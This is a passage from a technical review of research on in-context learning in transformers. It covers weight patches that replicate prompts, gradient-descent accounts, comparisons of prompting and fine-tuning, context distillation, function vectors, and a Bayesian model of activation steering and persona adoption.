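Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and carries a summary forward. With attention, the change that each further example made to the patch shrank towards zero, while with the recurrent network the changes stayed erratic. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. Both architectures satisfy the matching equation exactly, so the explanation has to come from how the patches change as examples are added.

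### Other layers, positions and architectures

The same method works in a deep model. One runs the model with the context and records each block's output at the query token. Then one removes the context and patches the first block to reproduce its recorded output, so the second block receives the same input at that token as it did with the context. One then patches the second block in the same way, and continues through the last block.

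Dherin and colleagues tried this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs of the prompted and patched models differed by only about 10⁻⁶. The algebra guarantees that they agree, so the check could show only whether rounding errors build up, not whether the model learns by updating weights.

In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the formula to later blocks, every token position and the placement of normalisation that most large language models use. They confirmed the extended formula in a five-layer transformer trained on regression. Their analysis covers only one step of text generation, and each position needs its own patch.

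Even an exact match from these patches can mean little. In Innocenti and Achour's formula, the patched block receives only the final query, even when the aim is to reproduce its output at an earlier token. The patch then has to account for the difference between the two tokens as well as the effect of the context. For example, it might have to turn the vector for "lawyer" into the output for "doctor". The formula can do this because a matrix chosen for one input can turn that input into almost any output.

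Most current language models lack the biases that Dherin and colleagues use to correct the skip connection. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put this correction elsewhere. In Llama and Falcon models it can go into the MLP's output matrix W₂. In Gemma models it goes into a vector m that rescales the MLP's output f entry by entry:

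Δm = (z_C − z) / f

The division is also entry by entry, but z and z_C now include what the skip connection carries past the attention layer. The division fails if any entry of f is zero, and it magnifies rounding errors if any entry is close to zero.

Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they compared the next token chosen by the prompted model with the one chosen by a patched model that didn't see the prompt. With 32-bit numbers, the two always agreed. With 16-bit numbers, which are more common in practice, they agreed 87.5% of the time. Using a more stable formula to calculate the patches raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

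However, Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the patches for every token, so the patches incorporated the prompt and everything the model had written so far. They acknowledge that the patches for one token don't carry over when the model freely generates more tokens. They also stress that being able to express a context as a weight change doesn't show that the model runs such a learning algorithm. Infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output, and in theory changing the last layer alone would be enough. The location of a patch is therefore weak evidence of where in the network the learning takes place.

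### Do pretrained language models learn this way?

The main objections are to the claims about gradient descent, since the token-patch result follows from algebra. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Von Oswald's construction shows that such weights exist for linear regression. The experiments don't show that ordinary pretraining produces them, because they trained transformers directly on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text.

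Von Oswald and colleagues partly concede this. They restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and offer the extension to language models as a hypothesis. Even in regression, the algorithm may depend on the size of the model. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek's group saw gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which computes the best fit directly instead of approaching it in steps.

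Shen and colleagues also object to the constructed weights. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far denser. The layer would also have to multiply by η/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt, but its weights are fixed before N is known.

Neither point is decisive. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices matter, and much denser matrices can have the same products. A layer with a fixed multiplier would still take a gradient step in the right direction, but the step would be larger with more examples and might be too large or too small.

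The objection about order is more serious. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Von Oswald's linear attention layer also adds up the examples without regard to order. But rearranging the examples in a prompt often changes how language models respond. Equivalent procedures must react to reordering in the same way, so in-context learning in these models can't be equivalent to batch gradient descent.

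Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. The result then depends on their order. For instance, we can fit a single number w to the targets 1 and 3 by starting from 0 and moving halfway to each target in turn. If 1 comes first, w goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If 3 comes first, it goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

This reply leaves an equivalence possible, but prompting and training would also have to be equally sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's predictions across ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. The predictions varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model trained on them with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. The objection doesn't apply to the token-patch, because a reordered prompt has a different patch.

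Deutch and colleagues also re-examined the evidence for Dai's claim. Dai and colleagues had measured how a prompt and fine-tuning each changed a language model's attention outputs, and found that the two changes pointed in similar directions. But they scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which can create similarity where there is none. For example, if two unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as a vector z, are added separately to z, the two changes have a cosine similarity of about 0. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 before subtracting raises it to 1/4. In a GPT-like model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the scaling step lowered the average similarity across six datasets from 0.19 to 0.10.

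The original comparison also lacked a demanding baseline. Deutch and colleagues repeated it with an untrained model, which can't learn from examples in its prompt. On the five datasets with results for both, the trained and untrained models each had an average similarity of about 0.09 in attention outputs, so this similarity evidently isn't a sign of in-context learning. For attention patterns, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that these measures assume the match occurs separately in every layer, so a looser correspondence could still exist.

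The network's structure also gives a reason to doubt that reading a prompt matches fine-tuning layer by layer. When a model reads a prompt, its fifth layer can use only what the first four have computed, whereas the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning uses to update that layer also depends on all the layers above it. Von Oswald's construction avoids this problem because the gradient for a small linear model is simple enough to compute within one layer.

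Deutch and colleagues tried a form of fine-tuning that works within this limit, in which each attention layer is trained to predict the next token directly from its own output. It raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. This method also had larger gradients, so the gain may have come from larger changes to the layers.

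## Do prompted and fine-tuned models work and generalise alike?

Deutch and colleagues compared what prompting and fine-tuning do inside a model's attention layers. Researchers also compare what the resulting models can do. They put examples in the prompt of one copy of a model, fine-tune another copy on the same examples, and give both new questions. The prompted copy can still read its examples when it answers, while the fine-tuned copy sees only the question.

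### Similar average scores, different activations

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared prompted and fine-tuned copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA updates to the attention matrices, on as few as two examples. They recorded the output of every attention layer while each copy answered 100 test questions per dataset, then measured the cosine similarity between the two copies' outputs. Similarity was low in the middle layers and higher near the first and last.

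This counts against an internal match, though how strongly depends on how much two fine-tuning runs differ from each other.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how well each copy's confidence matched its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time on answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

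ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A model that gives every answer a probability of 90% but is right only 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3.

Given four examples, the Qwen model had an average expected calibration error of 0.12 with the examples in its prompt and 0.31 after fine-tuning on them, across eleven combinations of training and test data. Average accuracy was 59% with both methods because large differences cancelled out. On film reviews, the prompted model identified the sentiment correctly 85% of the time and the fine-tuned model 65%. When the examples were film reviews but the test was on financial news, the prompted model scored 42% and the fine-tuned model 68%.

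Fine-tuning on so little data naturally makes a model overconfident. The loss keeps falling until the model gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, and with only four examples it can do that by memorising them.

### Training the weights to imitate a prompt

Mishra and colleagues then tried to train the prompted model's activations into the weights. For each training example, they put the other examples in the prompt and recorded the attention outputs while the base model wrote its answer. They then removed the examples and trained the LoRA weights to produce the same attention outputs from the question alone, by minimising the squared difference. Some models stopped there, while others went on to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with four examples, as accuracy in per cent with the ECE in brackets:

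| Task | Examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Imitation only | Imitation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 85.4 (0.13) | 65.2 (0.22) | 82.7 (0.28) | 90.4 (0.06) |
| Financial-news sentiment | 63.6 (0.12) | 67.4 (0.31) | 63.1 (0.24) | 78.7 (0.16) |
| Science questions | 87.7 (0.07) | 88.3 (0.07) | 90.4 (0.09) | 91.7 (0.05) |
| News topics | 30.0 (0.13) | 27.9 (0.52) | 24.0 (0.11) | 31.8 (0.35) |
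| True-or-false questions | 66.0 (0.07) | 52.4 (0.29) | 62.2 (0.16) | 62.4 (0.29) |

Across all the single-word tasks, the two-stage method was significantly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at every number of examples from 2 to 128. It was also significantly better calibrated, except with 16 and 32 examples. When Mishra and colleagues replaced LoRA with a method that only rescales the outputs of the attention matrices, imitating the prompt first still helped.

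On some tasks, there seem to be weights that reproduce a prompt's effect, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find them. On grade-school maths problems, models trained only to imitate the prompted model reached 77%, compared with 76% for the prompted model and 71% for ordinary fine-tuning. The imitating models also copied a failure. When the examples were science questions with four options but the test questions had eight, adding more examples made the prompted model worse, and the imitating models got worse in the same way. A shared failure like this is better evidence that two models generalise alike than a shared success, because models can reach the right answers in different ways.

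The imitation was poor on other tasks. It scored 48% on harder algebra problems, compared with the prompted model's 60%, and 7% on science questions with written answers, compared with 38%. Mishra and colleagues suspect that a rank-8 update is too small to capture the effect of longer prompts.

They also argue that ordinary fine-tuning practically can't reach the weight changes that imitation finds. Their evidence is that the LoRA updates from ordinary fine-tuning and from imitation were almost perpendicular, while those from imitation alone and from the two-stage method overlapped by 39% on average. But in a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random sets of eight directions overlap by only about 0.3%, so two ordinary fine-tuning runs might look just as unrelated. The 39% overlap is also unsurprising, since the second stage starts from the weights that the first one produced. The results support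 only the weaker claim that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't usually arrive at these weights.

### Agreement on individual answers

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three prompted language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat) with two simple classifiers on six text-classification datasets, measuring both accuracy and agreement on individual answers. For each test text, they gave every method the same 1 to 30 most similar training examples. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), chose the most common label among these examples. The other, logistic regression, trained a linear model on them.

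Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 20 examples, kNN and GPT-4o-mini scored 88% and 89% on sorting news by topic and gave mostly the same answers (kappa 0.86). Both scored 58% on telling human-written from machine-written text, but they agreed only about as often as expected by chance (kappa −0.02). Both were close to guessing on this second task, so their equal scores don't show whether they work alike.

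Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning behaves more like kNN than like gradient descent, but their evidence is slight. With 10 examples, GPT-4o-mini's agreement (kappa) averaged 0.49 with kNN and 0.48 with logistic regression, on samples of 50 texts per dataset, and it agreed more with logistic regression on two of the six datasets. The logistic regression also used word frequencies, so it is a poor substitute for fine-tuning a language model, as Narnoli and Surdeanu partly acknowledge. The two hypotheses are also not clearly distinct, because one gradient step in von Oswald's construction weights each example's answer by its similarity to the query, much as kNN does.

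GPT-4o-mini agreed more with kNN on datasets where human raters had found the retrieved examples more relevant (a correlation of 0.80 with 20 examples, though across only six datasets). On film reviews, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with a single example, while kNN reached 68%. The language model could already judge sentiment and needed the prompt mainly to specify the task. A fine-tuned model also starts with that knowledge, unlike a classifier trained from scratch.

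### Learning an invented language

A model may have seen a public dataset during pretraining, which can distort these comparisons. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing languages. A grammar with random choices generates strings of digits, such as "987" followed by "65" and "31", and the model has to learn from sample strings which sequences are allowed. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, giving each the same strings either as training data or in the prompt. Fine-tuning updated all the weights and ran for up to 50 passes through the data.

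A prompted model and a fine-tuned one can assign different probabilities to a string just because the prompted model has a long text before the string. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested whether each model gave grammatical strings higher probabilities than strings with one random edit that broke the grammar. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical string gets a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

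After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the six model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, although prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

To test generalisation, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar after the model had learned it. Fine-tuning had done better than prompting on the original language, but the two did about equally well on the new ones. Both did well only on the language with a single changed rule.

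They also correlated the two methods' losses on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They infer that the methods learn in similar ways at first and diverge as they improve. But the correlation may have fallen even if the methods stayed equally alike. In the main language, nearly every choice between rules is 50:50, so a model that has learned the language well should have about the same loss on all grammatical strings. Small random errors would then account for more of the remaining variation, which would lower the correlation.

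### Using a fact in a new way

A grammar test mostly measures whether a model can produce more strings like those in the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could draw conclusions that the training data implied but never stated. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the whole dataset in its prompt (an eighth of it for the largest datasets), then scored its choice among possible answers.

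One dataset came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions about "B is A". It describes fictional celebrities, some of whom appear in training only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the dataset in its prompt, Gemini was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing among the four names would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had followed a description during training, and the correct names had never done so, so its score reflects this learned bias as well as a failure to infer the reverse.

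On syllogisms such as "all glon are yomp, all troff are glon", fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better. A third dataset had 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but given nonsense names. Fine-tuning could reverse some relations in this dataset, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. For instance, a model that learns that eagles have wings has another way to link "eagle" to "bird". Prompting still did better on reversals and syllogisms, but it had almost no advantage over fine-tuning when the articles contained just one fact about a category.

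Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompted model to improve the fine-tuned one. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to work out what each article implied in combination with all the others. Adding these inferences to the training data brought fine-tuning up to the level of prompting on the celebrity test, and in many cases above it on the category hierarchy. As in Mishra's experiments, the weights could store something that ordinary training on the original examples didn't put there, such as both directions of a fact. But this doesn't show that the model learned to reverse facts by itself, because the added sentences often state the reversed fact outright.

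### Why the results differ

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on the invented languages and worse on the invented facts, and the type of test probably explains most of this. Fine-tuning reduces the loss on strings from the grammar, and the test strings come from the same grammar. But the loss on "Daphne Barrington is the director" doesn't require the model to produce the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find it from either the name or the description, and it has already learned during pretraining how to use text in its prompt.

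The number of examples matters too. Lampinen and colleagues also taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting was generally better with few examples but improved little with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives limits for both methods, assuming that the examples are independent draws from one task. A prompt's expected benefit stops growing once the context window is full. Fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in the window, but its benefit is limited by how much information the weight change can store. If that limit is below what a full prompt achieves, as it could be for a tiny adapter, no amount of data lets fine-tuning catch up. Real models may stop benefiting from a longer prompt before the window is full. Ghosh and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B,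 whose windows hold about 128,000 tokens, stopped benefiting from additional strings before the prompt reached about 77,000 tokens.

Some earlier comparisons also stopped fine-tuning too soon. Ghosh and colleagues point to two that favoured prompting, one of which fine-tuned for a single pass through the training data and the other for two to five. On the invented languages, the Llama 3 models typically needed 37 passes to reach their best score and the Llama 2 models needed 7 or 8, so a comparison after one pass mostly measures how quickly a model trains.

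Finally, prompting depends more than fine-tuning on what the model already knows. Prompted results on the invented languages varied with the symbols used, even when the grammar stayed the same, and were worst with tokens that almost never appeared in pretraining. Gemini's prompted score on the celebrity test also fell considerably when nonsense words replaced the names. Fine-tuning can teach a model unfamiliar words, whereas a prompted model has to use the representations it already has. Model size also matters, since a smaller Gemini model did worse on syllogisms with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

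On MNLI, a well-known public test of whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting on both familiar and new genres of text. This differs from their result on altered grammars, and it may overstate how well fine-tuning generalises. Qwen-2.5-7B did so much better than the other models under both methods that the researchers suspect it had seen the data before, and a change of genre may not make the task very different.

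### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation deliberately trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one language model serves as both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the prompt. Write c for the prompt, x for a question, y for the answer, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the one in training. The version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) minimises the average over questions of

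KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x, c) )

The student writes answers without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. (In this version the teacher can also be a different model.)

A token-patch replaces the prompt exactly, but for only one query. Context distillation trains one weight change to approximate the prompt's effect across many queries, so the change can be reused. However, every new prompt needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. The paper's method replaces these separate runs with a single mapping trained in advance.

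Distillation from a few examples has had mixed success. Mishra and colleagues trained small Llama models to match the prompted model's full probabilities. On grade-school maths with four examples, the distilled model scored 36%, slightly above the prompted model's 35%. On film reviews with eight examples, it scored 56%, compared with 77% for the prompted model. Matching the activations as well as the answers raised this to 67% on average, though the results varied widely between runs. Yang and Park's small transformers also generalised better when trained to imitate a teacher's activations than when trained to imitate only its outputs.

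Even successful distillation constrains the model's behaviour only when the prompt is absent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested what happens when the prompt is restored. They distilled system prompts, hints for simple games and general advice on solving maths problems, in 14 combinations of task and model. If the distilled model were equivalent to the prompted original model, restoring the prompt should be like giving the original model the same instructions twice, which shouldn't overturn many correct answers. In 8 of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy, and the model often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt.

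One possible reason is that the effects add up. Suppose a prompt shifts some activation by v, and distillation builds the same shift into the weights. With the prompt restored, the activation may move by 2v, which is too far. Wang, Chen and colleagues give a more general explanation: the training loss never involves the model's behaviour with the prompt. They added a penalty for answering differently when the prompt is present. The penalty made such reversals less frequent in 12 of the 14 combinations, with an average reduction of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. It also made the model's activations with and without the prompt more similar in the case they examined.

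Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how well a model uses examples in its prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. Models trained without examples in the prompt made worse use of a closely related example at test time than the base model did. Models trained with random examples learned to ignore them, and their translations barely improved even when the prompt contained a paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation. Models trained with only similar examples did worse when the prompt contained nothing relevant. Training with a mixture of related and unrelated examples preserved the ability to use a relevant example and to translate without one.

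## Can a prompt's effect be captured in one fixed change?

Context distillation uses gradient descent to store a prompt's effect in the weights. Other methods compute a replacement for the prompt directly from the model's activations, without training. The replacement can be a function vector, which is added to the activations, or a patch to the weights.

### How to extract a function vector

In the prompt "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", the activation at the last arrow reflects both the examples and the word "corn". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, separated the two by replacing "corn" with an unrelated word, such as "plum". They ran the model on this prompt and saved the activation at the last arrow after layer L. Then they ran the model on "corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's activation at layer L with the saved one. The later layers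 can still get "corn" from its own token through attention, but the examples are no longer in the prompt. They tested different values of L on separate data and found that an intermediate layer worked best.

They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers. The saved vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy achieved with examples, while the query alone reached 10% to 20%. The vector did far worse than that on some tasks. GPT-J turned capital letters into lowercase every time with examples but 46% of the time with the vector, and the smallest model's accuracy at translating English into Spanish fell from 76% to 26%.

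Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built the vector from a few attention heads instead of the whole activation:

1. Run the model on prompts with examples of the task, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
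3. Pick the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and add up their averages for the task in question.
4. Add this sum to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model.

On six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, adding the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8% to 84%. Adding the average of the whole activation instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the prompt's success the vector recovers. GPT-J's accuracy with the vector was 83% on capitals but 20% on past tenses. Its average over the six tasks fell from 57.5% to 40% when the new prompts used 20 other formats.

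A fixed vector can produce a different answer for each query, but it can't do so by moving every word to its opposite. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold", adding v to "cold" would have to give "hot" again, which is possible only if v is zero. The later layers must combine the vector with the query nonlinearly, and Todd and colleagues found that the vector lost most of its effect when they added it in late layers. So a function vector seems to select a procedure that the model already has, and that procedure makes the answer depend on the query.

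### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Function vectors did much worse on tasks with two steps. GPT-J gave the past tense of the last verb in a list 89% of the time with ten examples, but only 18% of the time with a function vector. For the plural of the last noun, the figures were 90% and 28%.

A good vector can exist even when the extracted one performs poorly. For "capital of the last country in the list", prompting with examples scored 32% and the extracted vector scored 15%. Todd and colleagues then took the vector for "capital of the first country", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector scored 60%, so the model could do the task better than it had with either the examples or the extracted vector. The same arithmetic failed on other tasks, such as translating the last word.

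*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies a more basic limit. It tests tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, such as turning singular nouns into plurals and plurals into singulars. In Llama-7B, a single vector worked for either direction separately. On the combined tasks it scored about 50%, no better than chance, although examples in the prompt often still worked. The paper explains this with a simplified linear transformer, in which one injected vector can supply only a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix can handle a two-way mapping only if the mapping leaves every input unchanged or flips its sign. Function vectors handle antonyms moderately well even though antonyms also run both ways, perhaps because the model computes them with a single operation, something like flipping a sign.

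Failures also depend on the model. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors made an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model capitalise words with 100% accuracy, but a Mistral base model with only 6%. The Gemma model also scored 100% on plurals, past tenses and capital cities, but 36% on reversing the sentiment of a text. A better method of building the vector doesn't always help. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares several ways to choose the heads and build the vector. On one language task in a small Gemma model, all of them scored between 27% and 40%.

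Most of this evidence comes from easy tasks with very short answers, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. We can infer little from such tasks about prompts that shape a whole essay or conversation.

### Instructions and examples give different vectors

A prompt can also specify a task in words, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If a function vector represented the task itself, instructions and examples should produce much the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this on about 50 of Todd's tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They had a large Llama model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. They then followed Todd's procedure, but replaced the shuffled examples with text that didn't describe the task.

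Vectors from instructions also worked, raising accuracy without a prompt from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in 8-billion-parameter ones. Even 4 is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The two kinds of prompt therefore seem to work through different mechanisms that partly overlap.

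Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could mean they carry different information. However, in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that a common representation could exist somewhere their method doesn't cover.

Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors worked poorly in most base models, which haven't had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When they took the vectors from the further-trained versions and added them to the base models, three base models did nearly as well as their trained counterparts. Those three could already carry out the tasks when given the right vector, but they couldn't produce that vector from an instruction. In the backtracking case, by contrast, the base model had the direction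 but didn't respond to it.

### One weight patch for many queries

To turn the one-query token-patch into a reusable one, Dherin and colleagues take K calibration queries. Let zₖ be the attention output for query k without the prompt and dₖ the change that the prompt makes to it. They look for the single matrix ΔW that minimises

Σₖ ‖ΔW zₖ − W dₖ‖²

This is a least-squares fit, which is better than averaging the K token-patches. Suppose W is the identity and two queries have attention outputs (1, 0) and (3, 0). The prompt adds 2 to the second coordinate of both. The two token-patches multiply the first coordinate by 2 and by 2/3, respectively, and add the result to the second. Their average multiplies it by 4/3, adding 4/3 for the first query and 4 for the second. The least-squares patch multiplies it by 0.8, adding 0.8 and 2.4, which reduces the total squared error from 4.4 to 1.6. The fit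 still isn't exact, because no matrix can add the same nonzero amount to both inputs, as a fixed vector can.

Dherin and colleagues tested the fitted patch on a one-layer transformer trained to do linear regression. With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those queries but not 100 new ones. As they raised the number of calibration queries to 100, the gap between the two sets narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the prompted model. They concede that no fixed update can be exact for transformers in general.

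Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues extended the method to Gemma 3 1B, a real language model, in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025). They work through the layers in order, comparing the original model run with the prompt to the patched model run without it. In each layer, they fit a matrix as above, with a penalty on large entries. They also fit a vector, equal to the average of the dₖ, to correct the part of the effect that bypasses the MLP. They think this explains why steering vectors built from averages work. It shows that the average is the best constant, but not that a constant is good enough.

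These are their results, as accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up a word in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. In another test, which involved rewriting toxic sentences, the patch reduced toxicity as much as the prompt did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions than the prompt's were (similarity scores of 62 and 68).

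Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results on translation and capitals as highly comparable to full prompting. That is fair for translation, but on capitals the patch lost two fifths of the prompt's accuracy. The dictionary results are perhaps the most impressive, because the model can't have learned the entries beforehand, so the patch must have stored them. But accuracy fell considerably when the question's template differed from the one used to compute the patch, whereas a prompted model has the dictionary in its context however the question is worded. The patch comes close to a task match on several tasks, but it generalises less widely than the prompt.

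### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Function vectors and static patches are meant to replace a prompt entirely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a formula, based on Bayes' rule, for how much steering has the same effect as a given number of examples in the prompt.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule says that

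log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(strength of the evidence)

Suppose a prompt contains questions with answers that a psychopath would give. Bigelow and colleagues treat each answer as evidence that the model should take on this persona, and they treat steering as a change in the prior odds. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N the number of examples and m the steering strength, their formula is

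log(p / (1 − p)) = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of steering, and γ is the effect of the examples. The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The steering term follows from assuming that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation h, say w·h + c. Adding mv to h then adds m(w·v) to the log-odds, whatever is in the prompt.

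Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. They steered the model with a difference-of-means vector at the layer where steering worked best. They fitted the formula to results from every combination of 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths, averaging the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted only four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages for each persona.

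To check the predictions, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions for the omitted strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

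### Why a small change can flip behaviour

Because the terms add up in log-odds and not in probability, the same steering can have a tiny effect or a large one. Take invented values of a = 4, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples contribute √N. Steering with a strength of 0.5 then always adds 2 to the log-odds. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering of 0.5 |
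|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

With no examples, someone testing this vector would conclude that it does almost nothing. With 25 examples, it changes the model's usual answer.

The formula also gives the number of examples at which the two answers become equally likely:

N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Here that number is 36 examples without steering and 16 with a steering strength of 0.5, so the vector replaces 20 examples. Raising the strength to 1 lowers the number to 4, which replaces only 12 more. Equal increases in steering therefore don't always replace the same number of examples, even when the formula holds exactly.

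These turning points are a harder test than the overall correlation. Many of the measured probabilities are close to 100%, so a formula can get a high correlation by predicting those plateaus even if it is somewhat wrong about where the change occurs. The predicted turning points still correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the formula had already been fitted to the same persona at other strengths, so it mostly had to interpolate between those strengths. It doesn't predict how a model will respond to a new persona.

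### How far the exchange goes

The fit shows that the two effects add together, but it doesn't show that steering changes a prior, because a vector that supplied a fixed amount of evidence would lead to the same formula. "Prior" is a reasonable name for something that doesn't depend on the examples, but the data fit both descriptions.

The addition also works only for moderate steering. For the moral nihilism and meaninglessness personas, it held for strengths between about −1.5 and 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. At much larger strengths, the model's answers approached 50:50, even after many examples of the persona. Very strong steering evidently disrupts the model, because if it only raised the prior, the probability would move closer to 100%. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

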